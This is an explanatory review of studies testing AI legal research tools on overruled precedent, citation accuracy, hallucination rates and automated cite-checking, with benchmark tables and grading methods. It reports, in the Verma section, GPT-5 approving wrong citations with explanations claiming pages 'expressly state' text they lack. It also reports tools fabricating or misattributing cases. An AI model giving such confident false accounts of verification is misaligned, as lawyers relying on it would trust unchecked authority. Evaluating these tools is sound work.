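The two strongest models failed in different ways on the yes-or-no question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 cases and wrongly answered "no" for five. GPT-5 answered "unknown" for three and wrongly answered "no" for 55, almost a quarter of the total. GPT-5 scored higher, but its errors are worse for a lawyer, who would probably investigate an "unknown" and might well trust a "no".

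A common error on the open question was naming only part of the answer. In *Payne v. Tennessee*, the Court overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*, but a model named only *Gathers*. Models also named cases that the Court had only mentioned or that did not appear in the opinion. For *Garland v. Washington*, a 1914 decision, a model named a case that was not decided until 1925.

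Results were much weaker for old decisions. GPT-5 named the overruled cases in 82.5 percent of decisions from 1954 to 2025, 53.8 percent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3 percent of those from before 1882. The oldest group has only 17 decisions, so 35.3 percent is six correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell far less, from 74.7 to 64.7 percent.

Zhang and colleagues blame training text that is mostly modern, which leaves models poorly prepared for nineteenth-century legal writing. Memorization may also have raised the scores on modern cases. A model trained on hundreds of articles about *Payne* may be able to name the cases the Court overruled there without finding the relevant passage in the opinion.

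Every pair in the study's yes-or-no test was a real overruling, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. The researchers also asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every such pair, but a model can do that by comparing dates. A better control would pair each decision with an earlier case that the Court discussed but did not overrule. The lowest scores are also strange for a task in which the answer is in the text, and may reflect a problem with the setup. All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

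### Labeling milder treatment

Most negative treatment falls short of overruling and is harder to classify. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, used Hellyer's annotations to test language models. They left out 28 of his 357 citing relationships because he had marked them as ambiguous, and found the later opinion on CourtListener for 239 of the rest. Four models then labeled how the later court had treated the earlier case.

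Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five broad categories, at 79.1 percent, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed labels, such as "criticized by" and "questioned by", at 67.7 percent. Most of the treatments were mild, so a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 percent on the broad categories, which makes these results less impressive.

The next table shows how many treatments of each kind Gemini 2.5 Flash found. The counts add up to more than 239 because some treatments fit two categories.

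| Category | Treatments | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidated (overruled, reversed or abrogated) | 30 | 70% |
| Criticized or questioned | 49 | 55% |
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 80% |
| Conflict noted | 16 | 75% |
| Neutral | 10 | 50% |

The model therefore missed nine of the 30 treatments that matter most. Of the about 15 treatments it labeled neutral, ten were negative. With the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini found two of the six direct overrulings and neither of the two reversals, although these samples are too small to prove much.

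Demir and Canbaz point out that ordinary accuracy treats all errors alike. They ranked the categories from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how far each answer was from the right one. Mistaking an overruled case for a neutral one is a four-point error, while mistaking it for a criticized one is a one-point error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error on the broad categories, about 0.39 points. The average is useful for comparing models, but a low average can still include a few four-point errors that could ruin a brief.

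Some of the apparent errors were reasonable disagreements. One court refused to follow *In re Matthews* because its rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model classified this treatment as criticism, while the answer key classified it as "not followed", and both labels seem fair. In another opinion, a court corrected a party's overly broad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model wrongly concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself.

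Demir and Canbaz describe the models' input inconsistently, in one place as only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case and in another as the full opinion. The test would be considerably easier with selected paragraphs, since someone would already have found the relevant passage.

In both studies, the researchers gave the model the relevant later opinion. A lawyer starts with only the old case and has to find that opinion first. Suppose 800 later decisions cite a case and one of them overrules it. A model could read all 800, but if it mistook 1 percent of the harmless ones for overrulings, it would produce about eight false alarms and might still miss the real one. It would also miss a statute that changed the rule, or a decision in which the court rejected the rule without citing the case. The accuracy figures therefore measure only how well the model judges a later opinion once someone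 has found it.

### An overruled abortion standard

AI research tools can present overruled law as current even when they have access to a citator's data. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial research tools from 2024, describes a Lexis+ AI answer that relied on the "undue burden" standard, under which a state may not place such a burden on a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus is viable. That standard came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Under the federal Constitution, courts now ask only whether the state had a rational basis for the restriction.

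The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the *Casey* standard, instead of *Casey* itself. *Reynolds* was a real case that no court had overturned, and it had a positive Shepard's symbol next to it. A lawyer who ran only *Reynolds* through a citator would have found nothing wrong, so the older case behind a rule needs its own check.

The researchers saw this answer in a trial before the formal study. In the study, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake. It cited three articles that all discussed the end of *Roe* and *Casey*, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

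Magesh and colleagues found other failures of this kind. Lexis+ AI described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as allowing police to search a car without a warrant when the driver could not produce identification. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool made the opposite error, describing *Millbrook v. United States*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law, as reversed by a Nebraska court. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska opinion did not mention *Millbrook*.

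*Rahimi* shows how quickly an answer key can go out of date. The researchers marked Ask Practical Law AI wrong for saying that people under restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, because that court had struck down the ban on possession. They asked the question in spring 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban that June.

### Why similarity search favors old cases

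Many research tools retrieve text by similarity. The software converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. That comparison does not show whether a passage is still law. Magesh and colleagues argue more generally that legal relevance depends on more than text, because the right rule also varies with the court and the date.

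Older, much-cited cases are more likely to turn up in a search because there is more text about them. Courts spent thirty years repeating and applying the *Casey* standard, and each of those opinions is still in the database. Suppose 90 percent of the closely matching passages state an old rule and 10 percent mention its overruling. If the tool picks five of them more or less at random, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that none mentions the overruling.

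The user's wording can make this worse. One question in the study was "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The phrase "undue burden" matches the opinions that applied the standard, while a court writing after *Dobbs* may have little reason to use it. Even if the tool retrieves the newer case, the model may still follow the old rule, because its training data probably contained far more text about it.

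Developers can add dates and citator flags to the search, but blocking every flagged case would remove *Chevron* for a lawyer with a question about the Clean Air Act, and would have left *Reynolds* in place. Blocking flagged cases may also hide the source of a bad statement. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat rules from overruled cases without citing them, and suspected that the software was suppressing citations to cases with red flags. One such rule, about when a court may decide both parts of a mixed lawsuit, came from a Missouri decision that the state's highest court had overruled on that issue. The text included no citation for the rule, so the user had no case to look up.

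Another option is to avoid searching court opinions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) rejects a search of all state and federal case law because it could return decisions that are no longer good law. The paper's tool instead searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. The paper cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions, though that seems high unless it counts only decisions that were appealed. An old brief can also cite a case that a court has since overruled, so a lawyer who copies from one still has to run its citations through a citator.

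## Measuring how accurately AI legal research tools cite

A lawyer can check a single citation by reading the case, but someone choosing a research tool needs to know how often its citations fail, which takes a test with many questions. Two evaluators can give the same tool very different scores just by counting differently.

### Running a test

1. Choose questions that resemble the tool's real work, and fix them before seeing any answers, so that nobody can pick the ones a tool gets wrong.
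2. Ask each question in a new conversation. Save the whole answer with its citations and the date, because vendors keep changing their products.
3. Split each answer into legal claims and pair each claim with its citations.
4. Read the cited opinions and grade each pair, for example on the scale from "supported" to "cannot be determined".
5. Give a random sample to a second grader, who sees the written rules but not the first grader's decisions.
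6. Report how often the two graders agreed, along with the scores.

The third step requires some judgment, since an answer may make two claims and put one citation after the second. Magesh and colleagues, who tested three commercial tools in 2024, accepted the citation for both claims if the source supported both. If it supported only the second, they treated the first as having no citation. They also accepted indirect support, such as a document that itself cites the right authority.

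### Two measures and two units

The graded pairs give two measures. One is the share of citations that support their claim. The other is the share of claims with adequate support, meaning that the whole claim is supported by one citation or by several together.

Suppose an answer makes three claims. The first has three citations that support it, the second has one that does not, and the third has no citations. Three of the four citations support their claim (75 percent), but only one of the three claims has adequate support (33 percent). A tool can raise the first figure by adding more citations to claims that are easy to support. The second figure is closer to what a lawyer needs, but it doesn't show how many bad citations she would have to find and remove.

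The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per citation or per answer. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers with five citations each, and 20 of the 500 citations are bad, spread over 17 answers. The error rate is 4 percent per citation and 17 percent per answer. A lawyer who plans to check every citation can use the per-citation rate to estimate how many she will have to replace. If she wants to know how often she could safely use an answer as it stands, she needs the per-answer rate.

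Rates per answer also rise with length, just as small error rates add up over a whole brief.

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw tools

Magesh and colleagues tested whether retrieval had solved the hallucination problem, as some vendors suggested. The tools were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides by the company's own lawyers instead of court opinions. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without a search tool. They preregistered their 202 questions, filing them publicly before running the test.

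| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | How did one Supreme Court case treat another? |
| Specific to a court or time | 70 | What is the rule in a circuit that disagrees with others? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in this case? |

The researchers graded every answer by hand in two steps, starting with correctness. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question. An incomplete answer counted as correct if it contained no false statements.

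In the second step, the researchers graded only the correct answers for groundedness. An answer was grounded if its key claims cited legal sources that supported them, and ungrounded if a key claim had no citation. It was misgrounded if a cited source did not support the claim or did not apply. For example, an answer might correctly say that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They also treated a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded.

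An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or a refusal. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
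| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI tied with Lexis+ AI at 17 percent only because it rarely gave a complete answer. Its complete answers were about as unreliable as GPT-4's.

The range of 17 to 33 percent is the rate of answers with at least one serious fault, which could be a false statement with no citation at all. The range is often quoted as a rate of bad citations, but the study cannot show how many citations failed because the researchers did not grade groundedness in incorrect answers. The results therefore don't distinguish wrong answers with sound citations from wrong answers with useless ones.

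The mix of questions also affects the totals. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of the 20 questions that asked for a well-known rule, but on eight of the 20 about how one Supreme Court case had treated another. GPT-4 hallucinated on one of the first set and 16 of the second. A lawyer who mostly asks about settled rules would have seen fewer hallucinations than the average suggests. Magesh and colleagues say that they made the test hard on purpose and were not estimating the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors could measure.

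Length explains part of Westlaw's poor result. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 21 percent of its complete answers. If both tools had made independent errors at the same rate per word, Westlaw's figure would have been about 31 percent. It was 44 percent, so Westlaw's tool probably also made more errors per word.

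The tools failed for different reasons. The researchers compared each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, and could assign more than one cause to an answer. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause for Westlaw, contributing to 61 percent of its hallucinated answers, and often involved documents that seemed relevant. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized users' rights in the things they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited was about an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which ran the game.

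To test their grading rules, the researchers gave 48 answers to another grader who had only the written instructions. The grader agreed with the original label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) on 41 of them, or 85.4 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37 percent of the answers. A kappa of 0.77 is good for legal grading, though 48 answers is a small sample.

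These scores are too old to be a sound basis for choosing between today's products. Magesh and colleagues ran the questions between March and May 2024 and noticed answers changing even during the study, especially from Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterward. The method is still useful, and the researchers kept half of their data private so that later evaluators can use questions that models are less likely to have memorized.

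Thomson Reuters refused three requests from the researchers to test its Westlaw tool, and gave them access only after they had published their first results.

### What "hallucination-free" meant

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and with its second-generation tool it explained that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This promise is narrower than many lawyers probably assumed, because a link can lead to a real document that does not support the answer.

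Magesh and colleagues show that a citation can be real without supporting the claim made for it. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool described a real 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia, in which another judge wrote the opinion. The citation still met LexisNexis's promise because the link worked and the case existed. The researchers point out that a tool could meet that promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

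A working link is still useful because it lets a lawyer open the opinion with one click. But when a vendor quotes an accuracy figure, a buyer should ask whether the figure measures if the cited cases support the claims made for them or only if the cases exist.

### Chinese research reports

Li and colleagues tested newer systems in 2026, including GPT-5 and several Chinese legal products. Each system wrote 72 long research reports on questions of Chinese law, following an outline of subtopics. The benchmark, LegalCiteTrust, applies three criteria to every citation:

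- **Existence:** whether a checker can find the source, such as the named law and article or the case and its docket number. A law that is not in force gets half credit.
- **Fidelity:** whether the report describes the source accurately, including its conditions, exceptions, facts and holdings.
- **Applicability:** whether the source supports the particular claim, rather than only sharing its topic or supporting something narrower.

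Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiply the three. For example, a real case (1) described without a key condition (0.5) and cited for a claim that goes too far (0.5) scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A report's Trust score is the average over all its citations, and a system's is the average over its 72 reports. Coverage measures how fully the reports discussed the required points.

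| System | Coverage | Laws cited | Cases cited | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui (legal product) | 0.40 | 360 | 0 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 175 | 1 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | 0.94 | 603 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Deli_DR (research agent) | 0.92 | 797 | 22 | 0.81 |
| Deli_LegalAI (legal product) | 0.87 | 564 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.92 | 837 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Qwen_DR (research agent) | 0.84 | 1,223 | 158 | 0.72 |

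Farui has the highest Trust score, but it skipped most of the required discussion and cited no cases. A report with no citations would get a perfect Trust score of 1. Li and colleagues therefore rank systems by a combined score that also rewards coverage and legal evidence, and Farui comes last in that ranking.

The choice of unit also matters in real data. Farui's average existence score is 0.94 when every report counts equally, but only 0.66 when every citation does. The failures must have been concentrated in a few reports with very long lists of laws, so a user would usually have received a report with sound references and occasionally one full of bad ones.

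Apart from Farui, the systems that cited more tended to be less reliable. Each additional citation is another chance to be wrong, but the researchers do not conclude that lawyers should want fewer citations, since a report needs authority for its claims.

They also gave Qwen 3.6 Plus search tools one at a time. A search tool for laws raised its Trust score from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding one for cases made the reports much richer in legal evidence but lowered Trust to 0.74. The number of cited cases rose from 2 to 146, and the checkers could not match 29 of them to a real case, even though the model could search for cases. Some of the 29 may be real cases missing from the databases.

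In a last experiment, a model revised these reports after receiving feedback on their citations.

| Version | Cases cited | Case applicability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 146 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Revised with feedback on existence | 104 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Revised with feedback on all three criteria | 74 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Applicability fell after the model removed cases that did not exist, probably because the benchmark gives full credit where there is too little material to judge, and this rule seems to have applied to missing cases. For instance, GPT-5's only case scored 0 for existence and 1 for the other two criteria. Removing such cases lowers the average applicability score without making the remaining cases any worse.

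Feedback on all three criteria worked best, but the revised reports lost half their case citations. The gain may also be overstated, because the same automated checks supplied the feedback and graded the revisions. Grades from a lawyer would be better evidence.

Most of the citations in this benchmark are to statutes, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these systems handle precedents, especially American ones.

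### Citing from memory

Chen and colleagues reported that, without search tools, no model scored as high as 7 out of 100 on LegalCiteBench for naming the cases a court had cited. These scores are easy to misread because the models were given only a lawyer's question based on the opinion.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list and the share of the court's list that the model found. If the court cited 20 cases and the model names five, one of which is on the list, the two shares are 20 percent and 5 percent, and F1 is 8 percent. The other four cases might be fabricated, or they might be good authorities that this court did not cite, so a score of 7 is much weaker evidence of fabrication than it appears. Reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into such categories, but the paper gives no counts.

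Another task describes a case without names and asks for similar precedents, but only the described case itself earns full marks. A model that names a wrong case still gets two points out of five, or 40 out of 100. Fifteen of the 21 models scored between 39 and 44, which is about what they would get by naming a wrong case every time.

The finding that models rarely report failure is more useful. In a separate experiment on 9,798 questions, Chen and colleagues added an instruction telling three small open-weight models not to guess and to say when they could not verify a citation.

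| Model | Declined without the instruction | Declined with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.2% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 37.3% |

By the benchmark's measure, the models got almost nothing right with or without an instruction allowing them to decline, so a well-calibrated model would have declined nearly every time. The best of them still offered an authority for more than 60 percent of the questions. The instruction is easy to add to a prompt and worth including, but a lawyer can't treat an answer as more reliable just because the model had permission to decline. Larger models may follow the instruction better.

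### Explaining why a court cited an authority

Research tools also summarize opinions, and a summary may include an explanation of why the court relied on an earlier case. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Italian tax judgments in *From Judgments to Issues*. They gave DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive general model, the full text of a judgment and had it list the legal issues, the authorities relevant to each, and the judge's reason for citing the more important authorities.

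Two experts with doctorates in tax law checked the results for 50 judgments. Of the 264 references that the model listed, 31 were hallucinated, usually because the judgment did not contain them or because the model presented another concept as a legal principle. A simple program that searched the judgment's text for each reference removed 29 of the 31 but also removed seven valid references, leaving two hallucinations among 228 references, or 0.9 percent.

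The reasons were much less reliable. Even after this filtering, the experts judged only 80.8 percent of them faithful to how the judge had used the authority, although the model had been given the judgment.

Both experts graded 20 of the judgments, which had 49 reasons in total. One expert accepted 40 reasons and the other accepted 37. Their counts matched for 27 of the 28 issues, so the difference came from a single issue. Matching counts could hide some disagreement, because each expert may have rejected a different reason.

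Piccioli and colleagues compared the stated reasons with the judgment that cited the earlier case, not with the earlier case itself, so a reason could count as faithful even if the judge had misread that case. They chose the model partly for its price, about a third of a cent per judgment, and expect stronger models to need fewer workarounds.

### Using AI to grade the answers

Reading every cited opinion is slow, so many evaluators have a model do the grading. Li and colleagues could grade 72 reports this way in about two hours for roughly 10 yuan, a little over a dollar. Magesh and colleagues decided against using a model because models of the time could not reliably distinguish a holding from dictum. They also noted that evaluators often cannot detect an error from the cited document alone, for example when a later case has replaced the rule.

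An evaluator who uses an AI grader should have lawyers grade a sample of the same citations and compare the results. Li and colleagues did this for 837 judgments about existence, fidelity and applicability. On average, the automated label matched a legal expert's about 90 percent of the time. The scores matched more often, at 94 percent, because some labels, such as "consistent" and "minor omission", receive the same score.

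The AI grader agreed with one human expert on whether reports described laws faithfully for 88 percent of 137 citations, while a second expert agreed with the first on only 80 percent. The first expert had led most of the work on the grading rules, and the second had been less involved. The team had also adjusted the AI's instructions using expert feedback on a separate set of examples. The high agreement therefore mainly shows that the AI had learned to apply the first expert's reading of the rules, not that it is a better lawyer than the second. Li and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as proof of legal truth.

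Running the AI grader twice is a weaker check, because the grader can repeat the same mistake. Its labels for fidelity and applicability matched its earlier ones about 90 percent of the time.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the citations deserve the same grade. In the check of whether cited laws existed, the automated result and the expert agreed on 98.8 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.73 for the scores. For cases, they agreed on only 86.9 percent, yet kappa was almost the same, at 0.70. Almost all the laws existed, so chance agreement was very high and three disagreements were enough to lower kappa. For this reason, Piccioli and colleagues used Gwet's AC2 instead of kappa for their quality ratings. It is best to report the percentage agreement and the number of items with any such coefficient.

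Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for their main grading. Three reviewers checked about 2,100 of the benchmark's questions and passed about 1,900, but this review didn't test the grader, and the researchers leave a larger comparison of the grader with experts to future work. Some scores look strange, such as those of the tiny DeepSeek model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 at correcting citations and also beat it, 53 to 42, at identifying an unnamed case. A grading problem seems at least as plausible an explanation as better knowledge of case law.

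The grader's model family may also affect the results. In the experiment on declining to answer, a Qwen model graded another Qwen model's answers, and Chen and colleagues caution that this could have affected the result. They therefore compare each model only with itself, with and without the instruction.

Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose 4 percent of a tool's citations are bad, and the AI grader flags 90 percent of the bad ones but also 5 percent of the good ones. It will flag 3.6 percent of all citations correctly and 4.8 percent wrongly, for a reported error rate of 8.4 percent, more than twice the true one. If the evaluator knows the grader's two rates, she can undo the distortion:

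true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here recall is the share of bad citations that the grader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good ones that it flags by mistake. The formula gives (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 4 percent. To estimate both rates, lawyers have to read some citations that the grader passed as well as some that it flagged. If they review only the flagged ones, they will find the false alarms but won't know how many bad citations the grader missed.

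## How well software detects unsupported citations

Software can now read a draft and flag cited opinions that don't support the claims made for them. Three measures describe how well such a checker works: recall and the false positive rate, both introduced above for AI graders, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Two American studies from 2026 measured these by inserting errors into real legal documents and counting how many the models found.

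### Three ways to spoil a citation

Verma took citations from federal court opinions and from briefs, and kept those that cite a case as direct support for a legal rule, about 2,060 from the opinions and 440 from the briefs. Treating the originals as sound, Verma altered copies of them in three ways:

- **Unrelated case.** A citation from a different legal document replaces the original.
- **Related case.** Another case cited earlier in the same opinion replaces the original. The brief collection lacked the earlier paragraphs, so this test covers only opinions.
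- **Wrong page.** The case stays the same and only the pinpoint page changes, for example from 1464 to 1467.

Verma tested fourteen configurations of thirteen models. Each was given the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. The model answered yes or no to whether the citation was on point and gave a reason. Because the model didn't have to find the source text, the test measures only how well it reads.

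| Alteration | Recall, court opinions | Recall, briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Related case | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

High recall shows little about a program's accuracy without the false positive rate, because a program that flagged 40 percent of citations at random would catch about 40 percent of the errors. The next table lists both rates for seven of the configurations.

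| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False positives, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False positives, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
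| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages in opinions, but it also rejected a third of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected very few sound citations but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. Much of the difference between the two is how readily they flag citations. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering was a clearer improvement, because it caught more wrong pages and raised slightly fewer false alarms, but it still missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in opinions.

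Every model did better on briefs, by 12 to 26 points. Verma suggests that a wrong page is easier to spot in briefs because they state narrower propositions, but did not test this. The brief collection had only 145 citations with page numbers, so differences of a few points between models there mean little.

A citation can still support its claim after its page number is changed, because a court may make the same point on two pages. Verma therefore had three legal analysts judge 23 citations from each collection, without showing them the expected answers. All three judged the same ten citations from each collection, and they agreed unanimously on nine from opinions and eight from briefs. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.88 for opinions and 0.85 for briefs.

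On average, the analysts agreed with the answer key on 88 percent of the citations from opinions and 84 percent of those from briefs. They disagreed with it about as often as GPT-5 rejected a citation marked as sound in the key. Some of the false positives may be real mistakes by the original lawyers and judges, and some of the missed errors may be citations that happen to support the claim. The analysts also had the whole opinion to read, while the model was given one page.

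### A page about casinos

In *Rubinstein v. Collins* (1994), the Fifth Circuit discussed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which clear warnings to investors can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. The court wrote that the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context", citing page 364 of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, a Third Circuit decision about financing the Taj Mahal casino.

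Verma changed the page number in the citation from 364 to 371. Page 371 describes competition among hotels and casinos in Atlantic City and doesn't contain the quotation. GPT-5 still approved the citation. It explained that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which it was communicated", but those words aren't on page 371 either.

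For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" something it does not contain. Such an explanation is worse than a bare "yes" because a lawyer who reads it would reasonably think the software had checked.

At least one of the explanations that Verma calls fabricated contains real words from the case. GPT-5 approved a wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision, claiming that the page includes a line about agencies not having to justify their decisions "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". That line is in the opinion, but on the page that the original citation gave. Because the opinion is famous, GPT-5 probably drew the line from its training data instead of the page it was given. If so, models may check page numbers least reliably in the cases that appear most often in their training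 data.

A model can accept the wrong case if its topic fits the claim. One citation to *Wesberry v. Sanders*, a 1964 decision on congressional districts, was replaced with a citation to *Bartlett v. Strickland*, which happened to be another voting case. A model accepted the replacement, although the paragraph quoted words from *Wesberry* that are not in *Bartlett*.

Ordinary software could catch many of these errors. Of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed in passages with a quotation, 92 percent did not contain the quoted words. Searching the page for the quotation before running the model would have caught nearly all of them, though scanning errors in the text would cause some false alarms.

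### Telling the model to check the page

Verma also tried a stricter prompt. It includes the earlier rule on when a model may write that a page "expressly states" something. Under this prompt, the model must also confirm that any quoted words are on the page and assess only that page, not the case as a whole. The prompt includes an example of a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

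The prompt raised GPT-5's recall on wrong pages from 55.5 to 68.8 percent in opinions and from 77 to 91 percent in briefs. It also raised the false positive rate, from 11.6 to 16.9 percent in opinions and from 14.4 to 22.5 percent in briefs. Across all configurations, recall rose by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs, and the false positive rate rose by 1 to 25 points. GPT-5's recall rose by 14.1 points where the passage quoted the case and by 10.5 points where it did not, so the benefit went beyond matching quotations.

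With the prompt, recall on opinions rose by more than the false positive rate in 13 of the 14 configurations. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose 15 points, while its false positive rate rose one point. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recall rose 18.7 points and false positive rate 24.5 points. On briefs, recall rose by more than the false positive rate in 11 of the 14. Verma's conclusion that the prompt makes models flag citations more readily without making them more selective therefore seems too pessimistic.

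The stricter prompt can still take more time than it saves. Most citations in a typical draft are sound, so if the false positive rate rises slightly, the extra false alarms can outnumber the extra errors caught.

### Cases that a court distinguished or criticized

In a smaller test, Verma used pairs of cases in which the later case had distinguished or criticized the earlier one. For example, if a paragraph correctly cited case A, and the court in A had explained why an older case, B, did not apply, Verma replaced A with B. B is closely related to A but does not support the paragraph. Separate sets contained correct citations to cases from such pairs.

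| Set | Citations | Result with the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished, unsound | 33–35 | 71–100% caught |
| Distinguished, sound | 24–27 | 0–74% wrongly flagged |
| Criticized, unsound | 34–37 | 68–95% caught |
| Criticized, sound | 17–18 | 0–76% wrongly flagged |

The sizes vary slightly between models and prompts. GPT-4o had the highest false positive rates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged none of the sound citations and caught 91 and 81 percent of the unsound ones. A single answer changes these figures by three to six percentage points, so they can't be used to rank models.

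For court opinions, every configuration caught a larger share of these substitutions than of the wrong pages, which doesn't support Verma's suggestion that the substitutions may be even harder to detect. The test doesn't show whether a model would flag that a court has criticized the case a lawyer cites, because the model only had to detect that the replacement didn't support the paragraph.

### The Princeton benchmark

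Liu and colleagues gave models a task closer to a real cite check. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appellate briefs, half of them with inserted errors. The other 300 are the AI-written holdings that Liu and colleagues had taken from the 2024 experiment on memory and compared with Westlaw. The texts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have one of the five faults in the researchers' taxonomy.

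| Fault | How the researchers produced it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Random numbers in a reporter that does not exist | 158 |
| Mismatched name | The name or number of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong page | A lower page number within the same opinion | 177 |
| Misquotation | Synonyms for one or two quoted words | 167 |
| Misrepresented content | A model rewrote the proposition, or an older model had misstated the holding | 416 |

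For non-existent cases and mismatched names, the researchers changed every mention in a brief so that a checker couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions of the same case. For misrepresented content, a senior author reviewed 40 of the examples and agreed with 95 percent of them. About 258 of the 416 examples come from the AI-written holdings.

### An agent that keeps a record

The main system in the study is an agent, a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action and uses the result to choose the next one. It can look up a citation on CourtListener, search that site or the web by keyword, open an opinion, search or read it, take notes, and think. It has 30 steps to finish. The agent also keeps a written record of every case, quotation and holding in the excerpt, labels each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the record after each action. Liu and colleagues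 also tried a design without this record, but it lost track of its decisions during long checks.

One brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited pages 608 and 609 of the *Supreme Court Reporter*. The GPT-5 agent looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and found nothing, so it tried page 599, where the opinion begins. It opened the opinion and confirmed both phrases. That copy had no page numbers, so the agent labeled the quotations correct and left the page check pending, noting that missing page markers were no reason to call the citation wrong. A later web search found documents with page references, and the agent never flagged the page numbers.

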